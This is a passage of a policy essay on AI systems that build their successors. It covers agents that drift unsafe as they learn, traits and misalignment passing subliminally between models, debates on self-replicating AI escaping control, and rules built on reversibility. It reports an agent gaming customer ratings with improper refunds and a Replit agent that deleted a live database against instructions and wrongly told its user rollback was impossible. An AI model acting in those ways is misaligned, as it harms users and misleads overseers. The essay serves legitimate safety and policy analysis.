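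### Agents that drift as they learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents often became less safe as they learned from their own work, even when nobody was trying to corrupt them.

One agent, built on the Qwen3-Coder-480B model, went through three rounds of programming problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes, its refusal rate on a test of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original agent.

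The change can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until its safety collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. A check at round 50 would have given no warning, but the developer could have gone back to a copy saved then and would have lost only ten rounds of learning and whatever money the agent had refunded.

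Drift in the weights was more gradual. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems they generated, and found that safety declined as training continued, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

Loading the old weights would have fully restored that model's safety but discarded any skill it had gained. Developers would rather keep the improvement and repair the damage, so a rollback can be unattractive even when it works. The repairs that Shao and colleagues tried were only partly successful. When they told the first coding agent to treat its notes as references and not as rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

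Another experiment let a program search for a better way to organize an agent's work. The procedure it found produced three answers and combined them into one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the procedure looked harmless. This was apparently because the combining step favored detailed answers, which can be more harmful when the request is harmful.

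Agents were also poor at rejecting dangerous tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that to 69%. If such a tool sends customer records to a thief, removing the tool later doesn't recover the records.

Shao and colleagues made failures likely by writing some of the agents' past experiences themselves and building many of the tool tests around known weaknesses, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. The results are still good evidence that an agent can pass a safety test and later fail it without anyone tampering with the agent.

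### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A saved copy of the old system does not help if a successor has already learned from data that the faulty version produced. Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that the successor may pick up the fault even if the developer removes anything suspicious from that data.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Their basic experiment had five steps:

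1. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

The student model sometimes shared the teacher's preference, although it was trained only on numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. Before training, their student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default standing instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing called it ChatGPT. A love of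 wolves is harmless, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also showed misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers intend, passing from one model to another.

The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues helped explain why by proving that if two models start with identical weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from what the teacher's training rewarded. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, in which the trait acts like a constant push on the teacher's internal activity, and a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers learns the same push.

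Building a successor on a different model may not keep it from picking up its teacher's traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models without a shared starting point when the teacher answers a wide enough range of questions. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* found that traits can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text expresses the opposite preference, so someone who read that training data for signs of the trait could miss it.

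Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. Many researchers fine-tune models with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions the model had seen in training. When the researchers removed these, the wolf model that had reached 50.4% fell to 12.9%.

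That is fairly reassuring about successors whose developers train all their weights, but less so about the many models that people adapt with LoRA. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a possible defense, a method that detected and blocked hidden traits without making the student worse at its task. The researchers tried it on one fairly small model with traits they had planted, so it may not work as well on a trait that nobody expected.

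A trait that passes from one model to another might fade in the next generation, so Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the training step ten times. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, had it produce number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. Each copy then produced the numbers used to train the next, and they ran three separate lines of models this way.

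When Vo and colleagues asked each model to choose an animal, the three original models, which had been trained to prefer owls, named the owl every time. Their first-generation successors named it 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. A model without this training never named it in 300 answers.

When Vo and colleagues removed the usual standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. But on every question, its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-loving originals. Adding this shift to an untouched model made it name owls in about 19% of its answers. Anyone who checked only the tenth generation's answers under those conditions would have thought the trait was gone. The internal measurement would be hard to use instead, because Vo and colleagues built it from the owl-loving originals, and a developer who didn't know about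 a fault would have no such models to compare.

A child either inherits a germline edit or doesn't, but every successor in these lines inherited the owl preference in a weaker form, with most of the loss in the first step. The experiment tested only one harmless preference in one model. The researchers also chose two of the three lines because many of the originals' answers survived the filter, so other lines might lose the trait sooner.

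The experiment also suggests when a developer could undo an inherited fault. Each generation began as a clean copy of the original model and picked up the preference only from its training data. A developer who had kept the original and knew which model had produced which data could therefore discard the affected data and start again. This is cheap for a small model but might cost too much for a leading one.

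### The dispute over evolving AI

Nothing in the owl experiment favored models that liked owls. But a trait that made a model more likely to have successors might spread instead of fading. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about this in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

Their abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms. They want regulators to control the replication of AI systems and to treat variants of a model as genetic material.

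The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close we are to an AI ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares today's AI to domestic animals, because people select it to be helpful and obedient. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that produces new versions of itself and keeps an archive of them. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open evolution. Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions have descendants.

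Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a safe model for AI. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that write software and use the internet.

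They also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and alter a model, the result is closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares it to dog breeding, in which thousands of people with different tastes produced many breeds, none of them especially selfish. This is a good reply to the claim that open models will converge on selfishness. However, nobody can stop others from building on a flawed model once its weights are published, the way a breeder can stop breeding from a dog with a hereditary disease. Some families of open models already extend to nearly 40 generations.

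Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures harder to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but observes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. But those breeders also unintentionally spread hereditary diseases among pedigree dogs. Similarly, a developer could fully control which models have successors and still pass on a fault it hasn't found. Boudry's argument is therefore more reassuring about AI that pursues its own interests than about accidental faults.

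In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. They think preparing for the worst outcome is the only acceptable course, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that precaution has often done harm. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. His objection is fair against a blanket rule but weaker against narrow bans that give up few benefits.

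They agree on one such ban. Boudry supports prohibiting the release of self-replicating AI agents and accepts that such agents would be very hard to eliminate. As with antibiotics and bacteria, an imperfect attempt would destroy the most vulnerable agents and leave the most resistant to multiply, so each failure would make the next attempt harder. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and thinks defenders would avoid a catastrophe. Even so, nobody could restore a world without such agents.

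Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone makes it measurable. They suggest assessing whether an AI system:

- can create new copies or instances without a person's help;
- can pass on memories, instructions, tools or code;
- can vary what it passes on;
- faces pressures that favor some variants over others;
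- has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each version's ancestry and to make each variant revocable. The records would be useful even if AI never evolves in the way Müller and colleagues fear, because a developer who finds a fault needs to know which later systems might have inherited it.

### How much of AI development AI already does

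AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

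Claude is also good at experiments with a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In another project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored progress from 0%, if the strong model performed no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, if it performed as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

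People still seem to have an advantage in deciding what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the company repeated the test with moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

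Anthropic describes full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, as possible but not inevitable. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how far it had automated AI research. OpenAI has said it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

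Faster development also makes people more likely to find problems late, because they can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has a Claude model check each proposed change. It estimated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The checks are useful, but a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes.

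Anthropic says that rare misalignment in today's models could become more common and less well understood as they build their successors, until people lose control. If that happened slowly, rolling back to an older model would become less practical each year. The company could still load the old model, but it might have to give up years of software that later models had written.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

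*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on its risks can keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), proposes a check between generations. After training a model much stronger than its predecessors, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it won't use the new model for research meant to make future models more capable.

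During the waiting period, a company could use a new model for other work but not to develop its successor. The proposal to transfer only male embryos after mitochondrial replacement had a similar aim. Men almost never pass on their mitochondria, so the change would not have reached another generation. With AI there is no such biological barrier, and only company policy keeps a new model out of its successor's development.

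Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. They can learn faster with AI than in medicine, because testers don't have to follow hundreds of children for years. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks, which they might do within weeks. This works only if the tests resemble the situations in which the fault appears. The tenth-generation owl models, for example, would have passed any number of tests that left out their usual instructions.

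Several critics think the wait is far too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. They estimated that waiting 60 days before using each new AI model for research would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days would postpone it by 37. The delay is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks.

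Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment almost indescribably inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if each generation brought a full 14-day wait, the delays would total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks such a long slowdown would probably also require an international agreement.

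These critics judge the wait mainly by how long it would postpone superintelligence. It looks better as a way to catch inherited faults, because researchers would keep using the previous model, whose faults people have had longer to find. But a fixed wait, whether 60 days or longer, could end before testers have found the new model's faults. It would be safer to require particular evidence before the new model contributes to the next one. Some of Amodei's other proposals could help supply that evidence. They include risk assessments, audits, and evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

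A company that waits alone may also fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). In June the company had argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. It favored a pause that leading developers in several countries could verify, with agreement on what would start it, what would end it and who would decide. Verification would be difficult because training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

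### Limits on how capable models become

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits to AI's abilities and to put safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

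Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model predicts about as well as someone guessing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI tests its models on internal code kept out of their training, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

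Pachocki proposes that companies not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behavior has reached a definite milestone. One attraction is that a company can measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before the model has helped to build anything.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with two objections. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 may not mean the same thing at different companies. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic warns that this may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce a much more capable model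 without crossing the limit.

Perplexity also can't show whether a model has inherited a fault. Two models could predict code equally well even if only one of them had learned to hide its mistakes. Protection would have to come from the safeguards that companies must have before they cross a limit, and someone would have to check those safeguards. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier. In germline editing, He Jiankui said he had met the published conditions for his experiment, and no regulator was checking. Kaplan's reply does discuss outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies.

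OpenAI has also shown that a company can stop temporarily. According to The Rupture Brief, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Altman and Brockman say this hurt its competitive position. A pause gives a company time to look for a fault before more models inherit it, while a rollback is still practical, though the pause itself doesn't undo any changes.

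Someone still has to notice a problem before ordering a halt. If a fault were discovered only after several generations, OpenAI would need saved models and training records from before the fault appeared, and would have to discard or recheck much of what its systems had built since.

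## Rules that depend on reversibility, and how well they work

Some laws and company policies already depend on whether someone can undo an action. The European Union can request the recall of an AI model, California came close to requiring an off switch, and AI companies tell their agents to take care before deleting anything.

For a rule based on reversibility to work, people must be able to tell beforehand whether an action is reversible, and the person who wants to act shouldn't be the only judge. The rule must also be hard to evade and apply to anyone who could cause irreversible harm.

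### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request safety measures against a suspected risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern, but the clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition.

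The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model, but not for models themselves. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back, take it out of service or disable it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments kept both definitions.

If the same meanings apply to models, a developer could withdraw published weights but could hardly recall them, as the case of WizardLM-2 showed. But both definitions cover any measure "aiming" at the result, so a developer that took down its page and asked everyone to delete their copies might have complied even if nobody deleted them.

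The Commission's recall power under Article 93 also doesn't cover many of the people who would have copies of a model. It applies to providers, who put a model on the market under their own name. A company that gives its weights away is still covered if it does so as part of a commercial activity, but a volunteer who reposts them on a torrent network is probably neither a provider nor engaged in commerce. The Act defines recall to cover only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI privately. Article 93 also gives the Commission no power over the hosting companies that could carry out a partial recall of a very large model.

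The Act may not cover a model that helps build its successor either. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. By the time Article 93 applied, a fault could already have passed to the successor.

The Commission would have its best chance to act before a company publishes a model, when it could still restrict the model to a hosted service. Whether it would know enough by then depends on what companies report to it.

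### Irreversibility in the EU's Code of Practice

Most of the reporting rules are in a voluntary code that the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints it with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

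The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists six characteristics that contribute to systemic risk. One is "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" as well as permanent ones. This wording sensibly treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, but it doesn't specify who would have to repair the damage.

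The code also lists three "essential" characteristics, one of which is that the effects can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on a model. Spread therefore matters more than permanence in the code, as it does in the medical rule.

Irreversibility probably has little effect on what companies do under the code. It helps them identify risks, but they have to assess four risks in any case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its model with levels defined mainly by capability and adding a safety margin. The margin has to allow for someone removing the safeguards, which is a reason to make it wider for open weights. But the code doesn't explicitly require a wider margin for a release that nobody can undo.

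Irreversibility does make a definite difference to the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a company has:

- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights;
- ten days to report a death;
- 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

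These deadlines don't follow irreversibility consistently, because death is as irreversible as anything on the list. The shortest deadline is also hard to apply. Two days after an attack on a power station, its engineers may not know whether they can repair it. If the company assumes they can, it could argue that the deadline doesn't apply. A better rule would require a quick report of any serious disruption that might prove irreversible.

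The code comes closest to a reversibility-based rule for published weights in its list of eight example safety measures. One is to expand access gradually and hold back the weights at first, but a company can choose others.

Companies also have to protect unreleased weights against theft, including by a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This duty ends when the company publishes the weights, since anyone can then download them, and it doesn't apply if a more capable open-weight model already exists. The company can decide for itself to publish the weights if it judges the risk acceptable. Independent experts normally have to test the model too, but the company can go ahead without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified.

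The timing of reports is a more serious weakness. A company must give the EU's AI Office a report on a new model by the time the model goes on the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report. That delay matters little for a hosted model, but for published weights even a report on the day of release is too late.

A modest change would be to require the full report several weeks before a company publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. The code suggests that most tests need at least 20 business days, so a company that tests properly is unlikely to be able to publish overnight anyway. An earlier report would give the Commission a chance to use Article 93 while the company still had the only copy.

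### California's shutdown requirement

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Amendments during 2024 changed how this requirement applied to copies on other people's computers.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced in February, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The definition didn't specify which person. If it meant anyone with a copy, no developer could publish weights and still comply. A developer could avoid the shutdown requirement only by certifying that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities.

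The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed in August was clearer. A full shutdown now covered training, as well as any models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An exact copy counted as a derivative, but the developer would not control a copy that a stranger had downloaded. A company that had published a model's weights could therefore comply by switching off its own copies.

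This made the requirement possible to meet, but only by exempting the copies that nobody can shut down. The requirement could still have helped if a model had misbehaved during training or on the company's own computers. Legislators also recognized that switching off a model can do harm, and would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill dealt with published weights mainly through a separate prohibition. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. When testing a model, the developer had to consider what other people might do to it afterwards. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on a sufficiently large fine-tuning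 run would become a developer with the same duties.

The prohibition suits an irreversible release better than an off switch does, because it applies before publication. It also takes severity into account, so it wouldn't have stopped a company from publishing a harmless model. The developer would have first judged whether a risk was unreasonable, but an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

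Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, quotes his explanation. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

The later bill, SB 53, relied on transparency instead. In July 2025 the committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down the models under their control, and noted that the bill would not require them to have that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 in September. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers now have to publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, send assessments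 of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. None of these main duties requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

For open weights, a report is more useful if it is published before release than after, because critics then have at least some chance to object. But they have very little chance if the report and the weights can come out on the same morning.

The law is also aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. This matters especially for open-weight models, because one that is six months behind the best hosted models can still be the most capable model that a criminal can run without safeguards.

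### Instructions to AI agents

AI agents take far too many actions for a regulator to review each one, so companies have put the rule into the agents' instructions. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asked Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions and said that the best time to stop and ask a person is generally just before one. In its 2025 Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI told its models to control the side effects of their actions and to tell users about them.

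An incident from July 2025 shows how such instructions can fail. The investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. Afterwards the agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

The agent broke a clear instruction, and it also thought the deletion was more permanent than it was. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes there is a backup has no reason to ask before deleting something.

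Replit responded by separating the databases that its agent uses for development from those that customers rely on. This works even if the agent ignores its instructions or misjudges the consequences. Other companies could keep deleted files for a month, or give an agent a password that lets it read a database but not erase it. These methods help less with payments and e-mails, which the agent can't take back once an outsider has received them.

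The agent has to ask a person before taking those actions. Asking works only if the person reads the request, and someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day is unlikely to look closely at the next one. An agent should therefore ask only about actions that are both serious and hard to undo, and explain what would happen if the action were a mistake.

A company's instructions apply only to its own agents. Someone who runs an open-weight model can write different ones, so a company's instructions protect better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

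### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic has promised not to delete the weights of its publicly released models, an action it could not reverse. This rule is easy to apply because a company can tell beforehand that it is about to delete the last copy. Keeping the weights also costs little. If a fault turns up in a newer model, researchers can examine the older ones to find out where it began.

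However, Anthropic made the promise voluntarily and can withdraw it, and the promise doesn't bind other companies. It also covers only publicly released models, though an unreleased model that produced training data for its successors could be just as important to an investigation.

A company that keeps a model's weights also has to protect them. Under the EU code, its security duties last until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Theft of a stored model could do as much irreversible damage as a deliberate release. This danger fades with time for most models, but perhaps not for one that could help someone make biological weapons. A regulator might reasonably prefer that a company destroy such a model.

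### Three possible rules for one release

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained, which is better than any public model at helping with laboratory work on viruses. The model clearly makes experienced biologists faster. Testers disagree about whether it could help someone make a weapon, and nobody knows how much more dangerous fine-tuning would make it.

| Rule | Decision | Evidence it requires | Main weakness |
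|---|---|---|---|
| Ban irreversible acts | Never publish | Whether anyone can recall the copies | Blocks harmless releases too |
| Review more strictly as irreversibility and severity rise | Don't publish yet | How likely and how serious the harm is, and how much of it a recall could prevent | Depends on very uncertain estimates |
| Try the reversible form first | Host the model now and decide later | What happens during hosted use | A trial may not reveal how people would misuse the weights |

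**A flat ban** on irreversible actions would be the simplest rule to apply. The regulator wouldn't have to settle the argument about weapons, because the ban would cover any release of weights that nobody can recall. But for the same reason, it would stop a company from publishing a small translation model. Taken literally, it would also stop the company from destroying the virus model.

Lawmakers could solve those problems by banning only the publication of dangerous weights, but someone would have to decide which weights are dangerous. The company could also try to evade the ban by giving the weights to hundreds of approved partners. Meta's LLaMA leaked after a similar limited release. The company could still host the model for millions of people, even though it can't take back an answer that helps an attacker.

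**A graded review** takes account of what is at stake. Suppose that releasing the model, whether hosted or with public weights, would bring a benefit of 10, and that a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000. The company could prevent 90% of that loss by withdrawing a hosted model, leaving a loss of 100. A partial recall of public weights could prevent only 10%, leaving a loss of 900. Hosting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 10%, but publishing the weights is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1.1%.

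For a translation model that could cause a loss of at most 10, the remaining loss after publication would be 9. That is less than the benefit, so the company could publish the model no matter how likely it is to be dangerous. The review is strict only when a release is both hard to undo and potentially very harmful.

Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open-weight model that surpassed the best closed ones, and much less for one far behind them. They also think the decision to publish should depend on how well society can defend itself. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checked its orders for dangerous sequences, it might become safe to publish a model that a reviewer had refused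 a year earlier.

No test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a 3% chance, and in the example that difference would reverse the decision. The reviewers would have to use their judgment, so they should be independent of the company and give reasons that others can challenge. The reviewers would probably refuse publication for now because testers still disagree about weapons.

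**Trying the reversible form first** requires less agreement at the start. The company could give the model to vetted laboratories, then to a wider group, and consider publishing the weights later. Biologists would get much of the benefit immediately, and the company could still withdraw the model.

A trial doesn't settle when to take the last step, though. In the earlier example with invented numbers, publishing brought 10 per period if the model was safe, but there was a 20% chance that it was dangerous and would cause a loss of 60. Suppose that hosting brings 7, and that the provider can withdraw a dangerous model before it does any damage. Publishing after a clean trial would then bring an extra 3 if the model is safe, for an expected gain of 2.4 (80% of 3). But if the trial always missed the danger, publishing would add an expected loss of 12 (20% of 60). Publishing is worthwhile only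 if the trial would miss fewer than one danger in five.

A hosted trial is unlikely to reveal a biological danger reliably, because the few people who want to make a weapon may wait until the weights are released. The company would therefore also need worst-case tests. If these remained inconclusive, it might have to keep hosting the model indefinitely. Hosted access would be enough for most biologists, but not for those who need the weights for their research or can't send their data to another company.

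The company could also satisfy a badly written version of the third rule by hosting the model for two weeks and then publishing the weights. The third rule therefore works best when combined with the second. The company would host the model first, and independent reviewers would use the results, along with other tests, to decide whether the company could publish the weights. None of the three rules would stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model.

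### When reversible steps add up

A rule that allows only reversible steps can still lead to an irreversible result. The company in the example might host its virus model for 50 laboratories, then for every university, and then for the public. It might next let customers fine-tune the model, and give the weights to a few hosting companies abroad. It could cancel any of these arrangements, but by the end other developers might have trained models on the virus model's outputs, and one of the hosting companies might have lost control of a copy of the weights.

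Suppose that with each step, the company loses the ability to reverse 5% of what it could still reverse. After ten steps, it can no longer reverse about 40% of what it could at the start. A reviewer who considered only the latest step would approve all ten, because each loss looks small.

In a staged release, reviewers could at least recognize the final step, publishing the weights. Gradual processes such as distillation or growing dependence on a model may have no obvious last step, so it is harder to know when to stop them. Evans's objection to weak barriers applies here, since it is difficult to explain why adding one more group of customers would go too far.

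One remedy is to compare each step with the original situation instead of the previous step. The EU code does something similar for new models. A company can skip some of the required work if its model is about as safe as an earlier "reference" model, and it can ignore minor gains in ability. But the reference model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out. This should stop a company from justifying each model by comparing it with a slightly weaker one that also skipped part of the work.

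Companies also need to review a model when access to it changes, not only when they train a new one. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change how they release a model, and to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

A regulator could also require a company to show that it can still reverse a deployment. Before each expansion, the company might switch the model off for a few hours, with warning, to find out which hospitals or laboratories can't manage without it. Anthropic's customers had no such warning in June 2026. A planned shutdown would reveal dependence while customers could still arrange an alternative. The company would also need to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, because a shutdown wouldn't show how many other models had been trained on them.
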